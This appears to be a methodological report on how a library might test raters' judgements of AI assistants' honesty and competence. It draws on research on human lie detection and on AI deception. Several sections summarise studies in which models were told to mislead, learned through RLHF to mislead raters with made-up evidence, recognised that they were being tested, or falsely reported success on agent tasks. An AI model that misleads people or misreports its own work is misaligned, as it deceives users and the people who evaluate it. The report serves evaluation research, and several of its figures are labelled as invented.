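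The reliability coefficient is uncertain when a study includes too few assistants. With eight assistants, an estimate of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, however many ratings each assistant receives. The minimum detectable difference can be estimated more precisely because it doesn't depend on how much the assistants differ. In Anand's data, the interval for the minimum detectable difference extended about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between assistants was wider than the estimate. Related assistants add less information than unrelated ones. Contreras notes that models from the same developer share training data and methods, and calculates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

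The choice of assistants matters as well as their number. If the pilot includes one very poor assistant and the library then drops it, the variance between assistants might fall from 0.20 to 0.05, which would lower the reliability of the 25-by-2 design from 0.78 to 0.47.

Using only one prompt per assistant is the worst way to save money. If 50 people rate a single transcript from each assistant, reliability is only 0.32, and even unlimited raters could raise it only to 0.33. The library would know only how each assistant answered one question, even if the raters agreed closely and the averages looked precise. Asking that question fifty times would show how much each assistant's replies vary, but not how it handles other questions.

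## Testing honesty ratings against known truth

A study can have enough raters and transcripts to give precise honesty scores that are still wrong. To check its raters' accuracy, the library needs a test set of excerpts where it already knows whether the assistant misled the visitor. Raters score the excerpts without being told which are misleading, and the library counts their mistakes.

### Building the test set

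Researchers usually get misleading replies by asking models for them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) told some models to answer questions informatively and others to give false but extremely convincing answers, then used a further prompt to delete any admission of deceit. That prompt removed every caveat in a passage, so anyone who reuses it should also apply it to the honest replies. Otherwise, raters could identify the misleading replies by their lack of caveats.

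A model told to mislead doesn't always do so. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told models to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question. The models abandoned the wrong answer in 8% of the conversations where they were supposed to defend it, and made false statements in 7% of those where they were defending the right one. Someone therefore has to check each excerpt against the facts and the assistant's log before labelling it.

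*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has useful rules for labelling deception. Labellers don't count ordinary mistakes, forceful argument or contradictions that a typo could explain. They count withheld information only if the evidence indicates that the assistant was trying to create or preserve a materially false impression. To avoid guessing at intent, the library can keep to *AgentDecept*'s rule that the log must show the assistant had the missing fact.

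The set should include honest mistakes, such as Assistant F's closing time, and misleading replies that happen to be correct, such as Assistant H's newspaper. If every honest reply were right and every misleading one wrong, the test would only measure how well raters spot errors.

Smith and colleagues also note that a model told to deceive may only be playing a character, with no intention of making anyone believe something false. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When the researchers asked for the most likely job of the person behind a prompt, "AI safety researcher" and "AI engineer" were very common answers for parts of the MASK test and uncommon for real-world prompts. This matters less to the library than to researchers looking for intent, because a visitor can be misled either way. But lies told on instruction may be easier or harder to spot than those that occur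 in normal use, so the test set should include both.

Suppose the library collects 100 pairs of excerpts from several models. (The library's numbers in this section are all invented.) Both excerpts in a pair answer the same question at about the same length, but only one misleads the visitor. Each rater sees one excerpt from each pair, so no rater can find the misleading excerpt by comparing the two.

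### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and bias

A hit is a misleading excerpt that the rater flags, and a false alarm is an honest excerpt that the rater flags. Sensitivity is how well a rater separates the two kinds, and bias is how readily the rater flags anything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, calculates them like this:

sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

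z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell the excerpts apart. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag excerpts.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct, if half the excerpts mislead | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Rater 2 | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.1 | −0.29 |

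These raters are equally good at telling the excerpts apart, but Rater 1 misses twice as many misleading ones. The percentage correct doesn't show this difference, and it also depends on the mix of excerpts. A rater who never flags anything would be right 50% of the time here and 95% of the time if only 5% of excerpts were misleading.

Another format removes this bias. In the game *RogueAI* (2026), a person must say which of two AI agents has instructions to deceive, and can't answer that both are honest. Raters 1 and 2 would pick correctly on such pairs about 78% of the time. But the library's visitors won't have an honest assistant to compare with the dishonest one.

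### How well people detect other people's lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the best-known baseline, combined studies in which 24,483 people without training or special aids judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages of about 52 seconds each.

The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They caught 47% of the lies and accepted 61% of the truths, a false-alarm rate of 39%. The average d′ was 0.24. The judges also showed truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than the evidence warrants. They called about 56% of messages true, although in most studies only half were.

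Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to detect lies. The advantage over guessing is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in social psychology but too small to help much in judging any particular message. No group in the studies averaged more than 73% correct, and Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score mainly to chance.

People lost little accuracy when they could not see or hear the speaker. In direct comparisons, transcript readers did not differ significantly in accuracy from people who heard the speaker. Transcript readers were more accurate than people who watched silent video, though only ten comparisons tested this.

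Experts, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, did no better than laypeople when both judged the same messages. The estimated difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.06. Across the wider set of studies, experts were more suspicious, calling 52% of messages true, while laypeople called 56% true.

In 2008, the same two researchers reported that judges differ little in skill, but the people they judge differ greatly in how credible they seem. If this also applies to assistants, searching for unusually skilled raters would waste money. An assistant that seems credible could also get high honesty scores whether or not it was honest.

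### Weak cues and the habit of belief

People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because lies leave few signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Hartwig and Bond, tested both explanations by comparing the signs that make people suspect a lie with those that accompany lying. The two sets overlapped considerably, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in separate analyses. People seldom relied on the wrong signs, so the main problem was that even the right ones were weak.

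Suspicion correlated most strongly with impressions of incompetence (0.59) and ambivalence (0.49). People rating AI assistants may therefore judge an honest reply deceptive because it is clumsy or rightly admits uncertainty, and may fail to notice a falsehood that is fluently written.

Truth-default theory (Levine, 2014) holds that people presume others are basically honest, and that this presumption is useful because it is usually correct. The theory also holds that lies are rare and come mostly from a few prolific liars, as *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) explains. Under this theory, people become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as a hidden motive, an inconsistency or a warning from someone else.

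Street proposes a rival account in which people have no fixed default. They know they can tell little from a statement alone about whether it is a lie, so they adapt their judgements to the context. Both accounts can explain truth bias where honesty is common. Their predictions differ more when raters expect to be deceived. Street's account suggests that truth bias should then weaken or reverse.

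*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory. The veracity effect is that people judge truths more accurately than lies, so their overall accuracy depends on the proportion of lies. The reanalysis focused on this effect, truth bias and the custom of giving judges equal numbers of lies and truths, which was followed for 343 of the 384 groups of judges in the original data.

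If judges correctly identify 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their overall accuracy is 54% when half the messages are lies, about 60% when 5% are, and 47% when all are. The well-known 54% is therefore partly a result of how researchers designed the experiments. These calculations assume that judges stay equally suspicious whatever the proportion of lies, which Bond and DePaulo doubt.

For the same reason, the library's raters may flag more excerpts in a test set where half the excerpts are misleading than they would in the real study. The staff shouldn't tell the raters the proportion, and should run a smaller test in which misleading excerpts are about as rare as the staff expect in actual use.

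### What may not carry over to assistants

Because people did about as well with transcripts as with recordings, the missing voice and face are probably a minor difference. Nervousness is a bigger difference, since Bond and DePaulo argue that people imagine a liar as anxious and ashamed, and judge speakers by how closely they match that picture. An assistant's text can't reveal nervousness through a trembling voice, though its wording can still differ when it argues for something false. Jones and colleagues found that models defending false answers more often acknowledged the other person's view first, and less often used mathematics. These signs are also weak, since a considerate, honest assistant acknowledges the other person's view too.

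Raters of assistants have an advantage because they can check what they read. The human studies excluded outside evidence and asked for an immediate verdict. Bond and DePaulo cite research on how people usually discover lies. When asked about a lie they had uncovered, people rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They said the discovery had taken days, weeks or months and had depended on physical evidence or other people. The 54% accuracy in the human studies is therefore a reasonable starting guess for raters who see only an excerpt, but a poor one for raters with a fact sheet and a search log.

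In many of the human studies, researchers told the speakers when to lie, but nobody knows whether an assistant's misleading reply in normal use is intentional. The rate at which raters detect people's intentional lies therefore also can't be compared directly with the rate at which they detect misleading replies from assistants.

One assistant can hold thousands of conversations. An assistant with a fault that misleads people may therefore resemble the prolific liar of truth-default theory more than the average speaker in an experiment.

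### What people do with a misleading assistant

The study by Jones and colleagues is the closest evidence on how people respond to an assistant that is consistently wrong. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an "advisor" and answered those again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

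In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who then adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Did participants learn the correct answers as they went? | Advisor previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
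| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce later reliance on the advisor. In Experiment 2, this might have been because each participant was very unsure about the fifth question, so nearly everyone followed the advice. Experiment 3 ruled out that explanation by using the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The advisor with the bad record persuaded slightly more people than the one with the good record, though the difference was not statistically significant.

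Participants' ratings contained some information that their choices did not. In Experiment 2 they estimated, from 1 to 7, how often the advisor had been wrong. The average was 3.0 for the advisor that had always been right in the first four conversations, and 4.0 for both others. So people without feedback had some sense that an advisor was inaccurate, but couldn't tell one that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong.

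Participants were even less able to say why the always-wrong advisor was wrong. In Experiment 1, those who had seen the correct answers gave an average rating of 5.7 for how likely it was that the advisor had made errors, and 5.9 for how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Raters asked to separate an AI assistant's mistakes from deceit would probably do no better, unless they can see the assistant's instructions.

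People resisted falsehoods better when they already knew the subject. Across the four experiments, when an AI advisor disagreed with someone in the first conversation, it persuaded them 82% of the time if it was right and 60% if it was wrong. If rejecting the advisor's answer counts as flagging it, people flagged 40% of wrong answers (the hit rate) and 18% of right ones (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.66. In the fifth conversations that allow the same comparison, many of them about questions the participants were unsure of, the hit rate was 22%, the false-alarm rate 19% and d′ 0.11. Jones and colleagues estimate that a correct advisor was about 1 percentage point more likely than an incorrect one to persuade people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and 17 points more likely to persuade those who were 90% confident.

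In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors did so 65% of the time. The gap appeared in the first conversation, before either had a track record. This fits the idea that people start by trusting an assistant, but the AI's messages were also about four times as long and contained far more mathematics. In Experiment 3, a static hint that named an answer without giving reasons persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

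These participants were users deciding what to believe, whereas the library's raters would be reading someone else's conversation. Raters may be more detached, but they can't ask the assistant anything. Spotting misleading language also isn't easy, even for researchers who know the right answers. Two of the paper's authors coded a sample of conversations, and their agreement on misleading statements (kappa = 0.36) was the lowest of any category.

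### When few excerpts are dishonest

Suppose the library has 2,000 excerpts, of which 5% are dishonest, and its raters do as well as the judges in the human studies. They flag 47 of the 100 dishonest excerpts and 741 (39%) of the 1,900 honest ones. About 6% of the 788 flagged excerpts are dishonest, only slightly more than the 5% expected from picking excerpts at random.

Comparing assistants this way is just as hard. If 5% of Assistant A's excerpts and 20% of Assistant D's are dishonest, these raters will flag 39.4% of A's and 40.6% of D's. Even if the flags were independent, the library would need about 26,000 excerpts from each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. And if A's style annoyed raters enough to raise the false-alarm rate on its excerpts by two percentage points, A would look less honest than D.

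Taking a majority vote seems an obvious remedy, but it can catch fewer lies than one rater does. When each rater has a 47% chance of flagging a dishonest excerpt, the most likely verdict from each is "honest", and a vote reinforces the more likely verdict. For five independent raters, the chance that at least three flag the excerpt is:

10 × 0.47³ × 0.53² + 5 × 0.47⁴ × 0.53 + 0.47⁵ = 0.44

| Rule for flagging an excerpt | Dishonest excerpts flagged | Honest excerpts flagged | Share of flagged excerpts that are dishonest |
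|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 47% | 39% | 6.0% |
| At least 2 of 5 raters | 77% | 65% | 5.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 raters | 44% | 30% | 7.2% |
| At least 51 of 101 raters | 27% | 1% | About 53% |

The vote has some value because it removes false alarms faster than it removes correct flags. With 101 raters, about half of the flagged excerpts would be dishonest, but nearly three quarters of the dishonest ones would go unflagged. Lowering the threshold to two raters out of five catches more dishonest excerpts but also flags most of the honest ones.

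This arithmetic assumes that every lie is equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that 84% of raters would notice each obvious lie, only 10% would notice each subtle one, and half the lies are of each kind. The average is still 47%. A majority vote of five raters would then catch 49% of the lies overall, but about 97% of the obvious ones and 1% of subtle ones like Assistant C's invented book.

### What helps raters

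Giving raters the facts is likely to help most. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied less on an advisor with a bad record only when they learned the correct answers. Suppose fact sheets raise the library's hit rate to 90% and cut its false-alarm rate to 5%. Raters would then flag 185 of the 2,000 excerpts, and 90 of those (49%) would be dishonest. A librarian could check all 185 against the logs. The library would also need only about 120 excerpts per assistant to distinguish A from D, instead of 26,000.

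With a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, reducing false alarms matters more than catching more lies. Catching every lie would increase the dishonest share of flagged excerpts only from 49% to 51%, but cutting false alarms to 2% would increase it to 70%.

Tools that deliver a verdict are less promising than tools that find evidence. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that programs trained on the language of lies and truths sometimes outperform people, but rarely by enough for researchers to abandon human judgement. People also use such programs badly. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people written accounts of experiences such as car accidents, along with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the more accurate detector more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it,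 especially when it called the account a lie. Their changes either worsened the detector's performance or had no effect on it.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and reluctance to accuse anyone of lying both contributed. Showing raters a catalogue search that finds no such book avoids part of this problem, because they can see the evidence and don't have to accuse anyone. The search still has to be reliable, since a missing catalogue entry doesn't prove that a book doesn't exist.

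Specific questions help too. In research reviewed by Loconte and colleagues, people reach about 70% accuracy when they use structured methods, such as scoring a statement against a list of criteria or judging only how detailed it is. The library shouldn't have raters judge only detail, because an assistant can easily invent a page number. It should ask them to mark the sentence that the fact sheet or log contradicts, or to name the missing fact that would have changed the visitor's decision. Counting only flags that include one of these should reduce false alarms based on tone.

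In some of the structured methods, an interviewer asks about something they already have evidence on. The library's staff can do this during the conversations. After Assistant H names the *Gazette*, they could ask which index entry it found. If it describes an entry that isn't in the log, the excerpt contains a much clearer falsehood than before. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* likewise concludes that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently works better than teaching people which signs to look for. The staff should ask every assistant equivalent questions and analyse these excerpts separately, because visitors to a library website seldom question an assistant this closely.

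To test whether its fact sheets help, the library can give them to a randomly chosen half of the raters and compare the two halves' hits and false alarms on the test set. If raters with fact sheets still miss invented sources, the sheets should also list which of the sources named in the replies exist.

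## Testing competence ratings against measured performance

Competence is easier to check than honesty because it doesn't require finding out what the assistant knew. A library, for example, can check its assistant's replies about fines against the fee list and its room bookings against the calendar. Researchers can then compare the results with raters' scores, first for single replies and then for the ranking of assistants.

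Some assistants report success after failing, as the agent with the return label did, so their performance has to be measured independently of the transcript. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how often AI agents do this. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate apps through software commands, the overall rate of false success was 75.8%. A rater who trusted the agents' closing messages would have badly overestimated their competence.

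### Single replies and rankings

Raters can have a fairly low overall error rate and still approve most of the wrong replies. In an invented example, librarians compare 80 replies with an answer key and find 56 right and 24 wrong. Raters who haven't seen the key approve 49 of the right replies and 14 of the wrong ones. They make 21 errors (7 wrong rejections and 14 wrong approvals), an overall error rate of 26%, but their false-approval rate is 58% (14 of 24). They reject 10 of the wrong replies, fewer than the 12 that coin tosses would reject on average.

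When raters score replies on a scale, the library can count how often a right reply scores higher than a wrong one, as DeLucia and colleagues did for complete and incomplete medical answers. Unlike the error rate, this figure doesn't depend on a pass mark or on how many replies are right.

A ranking needs a measured result for each assistant, such as the share of 50 test questions it answers correctly. (These figures are invented too.)

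| Assistant | Questions answered correctly | Average competence rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 5.6 |
| B | 84% | 5.9 |
| F | 80% | 5.3 |
| G | 76% | 5.7 |
| E | 70% | 4.9 |
| H | 66% | 5.0 |
| C | 62% | 5.8 |
| D | 58% | 4.4 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.48. Most of the mismatch comes from Assistant C, which ranks seventh for accuracy but second in the ratings. Without C, the correlation is 0.79. With only eight assistants, the 95% interval around 0.48 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the coefficient is of little use by itself. Knowing that the raters overestimated C is more useful.

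### Raters and models trained on human feedback

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the founding experiment. It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes an assistant's mistakes harder to spot. In the usual form of RLHF, a "reward model" learns to predict which replies people will approve, and developers then train the assistant to earn high predicted scores. The experiment used small models from 2023, so its figures don't measure current assistants.

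In the question-answering task, 35 people saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. For each task, raters judged the model's replies to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

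| Task | Change in approval after training | Raters' error rate | Wrong replies that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so a buyer who chose between the two versions by approval ratings would have picked the trained one and gained almost no accuracy. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, nearly all of the raters' extra errors in programming would have been approvals of wrong programs.

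The raters were just as careful after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But few people can read 3,800 words in three minutes, which helps explain why, with only two answers to choose from, the raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained.

After training, the model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied on three to five tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

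In the programming study, two raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but a rater's verdict correlated with the program's actual correctness at only 0.49.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what caused the misleading replies. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether it was correct. They reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and some smaller changes, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone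 don't reproduce the original result.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes Wen and colleagues' reply that such cuts are common in training software and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The critics' case is stronger for ordinary training, because a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. However, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human raters, in which experienced readers approved about two thirds of the wrong replies, whatever made those replies misleading. The experiment is good evidence that persuasive text can mislead careful raters, but weak evidence that standard training causes this.

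### Results with newer models

Liang and colleagues found a related pattern in 2025. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its replies earned the evaluator's top satisfaction score, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language they studied also became more common in their shopping test. However, they did not measure how often this language led raters to a wrong verdict.

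Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how often people misjudged answers. They showed high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw something different alongside the question. The figures for wrong answers in this table are calculated from the other two columns.

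| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support the conclusion about traces. People who saw one accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, and they were as accurate overall as the two-sided group. With about 200 judgements per group, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of at least 7 points, which is too large to rank the five formats reliably.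 The study does show that people who can't check an answer do little better than chance, since they were wrong 40% to 46% of the time whichever format they saw.

### What raters use instead of correctness

Raters who can't tell whether a reply is correct have to rely on cues they can see, such as confidence. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students about mistakes that AI models had made. Several wrote that a confident, clear answer could make them believe something false, and one described code that looked right but failed when tested. The students eventually caught these mistakes, so the survey can't show how often confidence misled them without their ever noticing. Wen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed replies that were assertive, flattering or long.

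The effect of length is less consistent. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people who evaluated several models over three rounds of tasks relied on length, formality and the number of citations, increasingly so as the tasks became denser. But when the students in the survey described what made them suspicious of an answer, nearly a fifth of their comments were about replies that were too long, too detailed, too general or off the point. Long replies may impress raters who are skimming but annoy those who know the subject.

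Oliveira and colleagues also report that good organisation hid errors from their evaluators. They didn't test the same content with different formatting, so their study can't show how much headings or bullet points add to a score.

Agreeing with the user also improves an assistant's ratings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. This fits Eder and colleagues' finding that participants thought a chatbot more competent when it shared their opinion.

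In one study on warmth, people read a transcript, as the library's raters do. Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025), in *Robots with Attitudes*, had 66 people each read one of two chats in which a chatbot guesses the word a person has in mind. One chatbot was polite, while the other made snide remarks and showed little interest. Both guessed the word in the end, but readers rated the polite one as more intelligent, at 0.47 against 0.25 on a slider where 0 was neutral (p = .030).

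This result is weak evidence that friendliness alone makes an assistant seem clever. The rude chatbot was also less cooperative, so people could reasonably doubt its competence at a guessing game. The study used only one chat of each kind, so some other difference between the two could explain the result. Intelligence was also one of six questions, and a p-value of .030 wouldn't be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

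Becker and colleagues then gave the two personalities to a robot that guessed what people were drawing. Both versions used the same image-recognition program, and their scores were nearly equal. The 63 participants liked the polite version more and felt safer with it, but the researchers report no significant difference in how intelligent the two versions seemed.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied warmth and competence separately. Fifty-eight people chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each quality, and rated each combination from 1 to 7.

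| Instruction changed from minimal to maximal | Perceived competence | Perceived warmth | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.97 | +0.86 | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +0.40 | +2.83 | +0.60 |

Warmth raised perceived competence less than a seventh as much as the competence instruction did, and all of that gain came between minimal and medium warmth. A cold assistant may therefore be rated slightly less competent, but making a friendly one friendlier probably won't raise its competence rating. The participants were users, not outside raters, and the study measured only their impressions. The warmer instructions could also have improved the answers.

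People can also miss real differences in ability when the conversation is too easy to reveal them. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (Volf and Frederiksen, 2026), 19 people talked for two minutes with each of three robot faces, which ran models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They didn't rate the largest model as significantly more intelligent than the smaller ones. But the robots were making small talk, with instructions to keep most replies under two sentences, and each model always had the same face colour, which may have affected the ratings. With only 19 people, the study would also have missed most differences smaller than about two thirds of a standard deviation. People who used AI more often tended to rank the largest model higher for intelligence (a correlation of 0.62), though this result was exploratory. The lesson for the library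 is to include questions hard enough for a weak assistant to get wrong.

### Testing for a halo effect

In Kadambi and colleagues' study, instructing the chatbot to be more competent also made it seem warmer. The library needs to know whether competence raises its honesty scores too.

The analysis can start by correlating average honesty and competence ratings across the eight assistants. These averages may correlate strongly because a well-built assistant could be better at both. The staff should therefore also subtract each assistant's averages from its excerpts' scores and correlate what remains, which shows whether the two ratings rise and fall together within an assistant. Even that correlation can reflect a real link, because an excerpt with an invented book is both dishonest and unhelpful.

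Comparing raters helps separate a real link between honesty and competence from a halo effect. Suppose a rater's honesty scores correlate at 0.60 with their own competence scores but at only 0.25 with another rater's. A real link should appear in both figures, so much of the gap probably comes from each rater's overall impression of the excerpt. This comparison does not detect a halo effect that all the raters share, such as one created by a fluent style.

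The library can test for a shared halo with an experiment that varies only the competence of Assistant F's reply about closing time. In both versions F accurately reports what the web page lists, but in one the page is out of date, so the answer is wrong. The fact sheet gives the true closing time and shows what F read. If raters give the wrong answer a lower honesty score, competence is affecting their honesty ratings.

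Two versions of Assistant H's reply can test the reverse, whether honesty affects competence ratings. Both correctly name the *Gazette*. In one, H falsely claims to have found the report in the index, and in the other it admits that the search found nothing and that it is guessing. Raters score competence by how much of what the visitor needed is right, so both versions should get the same score. A lower score for the version with the false claim would be a halo effect from honesty.

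Each rater should see only one version of a reply, and the library would need perhaps 20 replies of each kind. The analysis should compare the halo, which is the drop in honesty scores caused by a wrong answer, with the drop caused by a lie. If a wrong answer lowers honesty scores by 0.8 points and a lie lowers them by 2.4, the halo is a third as large as the effect of a lie. That is enough to put an honest but inaccurate assistant below a slightly dishonest one.

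### When perceived competence is the right target

If the library wants to know whether visitors will follow a reply or ask at the desk, their impression of the reply is what matters, because correct advice doesn't help someone who ignores it. The study then has to test its ratings against what visitors do, not against an answer key.

The library still needs the answer key to decide whether visitors benefit from following the advice. In the invented table, Assistant C answers 62% of questions correctly and Assistant D 58%. Suppose visitors follow 90% of C's replies, because it seems competent, and half of D's. Out of 100 visitors, C would help 56 and mislead 34, while D would help 29 and mislead 21. Which assistant is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The library might choose C for questions about opening hours, but it should probably reject both for advice about medicines.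 Readers can't weigh this choice if a report gives only "competence: 5.8" for C, so the report should label the score "perceived competence" and print the measured accuracy beside it.

### Remedies

Giving raters reference answers is the best remedy when a question has a known answer, though most of the evidence is indirect. Seeing the correct answers helped participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but the exam chatbot's raters had reference answers and still disagreed about completeness.

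More time should help when the rater has the evidence but needs a while to read it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' passages. But the researchers didn't give any of their own raters extra time, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The library could measure it by letting a randomly chosen half of its raters work without a time limit.

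How much a checking tool helps depends on the checks people make with it. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run the code, yet their error rate still reached 45.7%. In a pilot, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full test set averaged 34. Giving raters a complete set of tests would be better than asking them to write their own. Nearly half of the comments about detecting errors from Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described some form of verification, but 30% of those involved questioning the same model again, which may just repeat its mistake.

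When no answer key exists, raters could read arguments for and against the reply. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who did this accepted 47% of wrong answers, the lowest rate in the study, compared with 53% for those who saw only the answer. The study was too small to establish a difference of this size, so the library should try the method on replies it has already checked.

Hiding differences in style means rewriting every reply in the same plain format before raters see it. The case for doing this is based on evidence that style affects scores, not on a test of whether rewriting helps. Rewriting can accidentally correct an error or drop a caveat, so someone has to compare each new version with the original. The new version must also preserve how confident the assistant sounded, because raters need that to judge honesty. The library could show the original replies to half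 of its raters and the rewritten ones to the rest. If Assistant C falls from second place to seventh when its replies are rewritten, the staff will know that its style had raised its rating.

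## Predicting an assistant's behaviour from a short sample

Raters with the search log can confirm that Assistant E's reply about e-readers is honest, but they can't tell whether E will be as honest with a visitor who insists on an answer, or twenty turns into a conversation about council tax.

### The same prompt again

Repeatability is how closely an assistant's replies match when it receives the same prompt again. Consistency is how similarly it behaves across tasks, users and conversations. An assistant can be highly repeatable but inconsistent.

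In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Each model's answers were consistent enough that the researchers could identify the model from them. But the answers differed between languages. Kimi K2, for example, gave no usable answer to 34% of the English items and 6% of the Chinese ones. Questionnaire answers may also not reflect how the models behave.

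Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study by Oh and Demberg of how GPT models judged moral dilemmas. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

Dishonest answers may be less repeatable than honest ones. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), researchers gave models scenarios with an honest and a deceptive option, then reworded the scenarios or generated new answers. Deceptive choices often became honest, while honest ones generally stayed the same. If ordinary conversations follow this pattern, one misleading excerpt is weak evidence that the assistant would mislead the next visitor who asks the same question. The library can check how often the assistant misleads by generating each reply ten times and counting the misleading ones.

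### From one task to another

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, tested how well behaviour carries over between tasks. They collected 345,667 records of AI agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task, such as dialogue, research and software engineering. They calculated 318 features from each record, some describing the agent's actions, such as how often it planned, and others its wording, such as how often it wrote "we". They adjusted the features statistically for the task and for the software connecting the model to its tools.

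The researchers measured how repeatable each feature was within a task by applying the split-half method to each model's runs. Of the 318 features, 179 had a reliability of at least 0.70. For each feature, they then correlated the models' averages on one task with their averages on another. Only 118 of the 179 reached an average correlation of 0.30, so a third of the repeatable features failed a fairly lenient test of consistency across tasks. Finally, they kept the 79 features for which differences between models explained at least 10% of the variation between runs.

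| Feature | Reliability within a task | Consistency across tasks | Variation between runs explained by the model |
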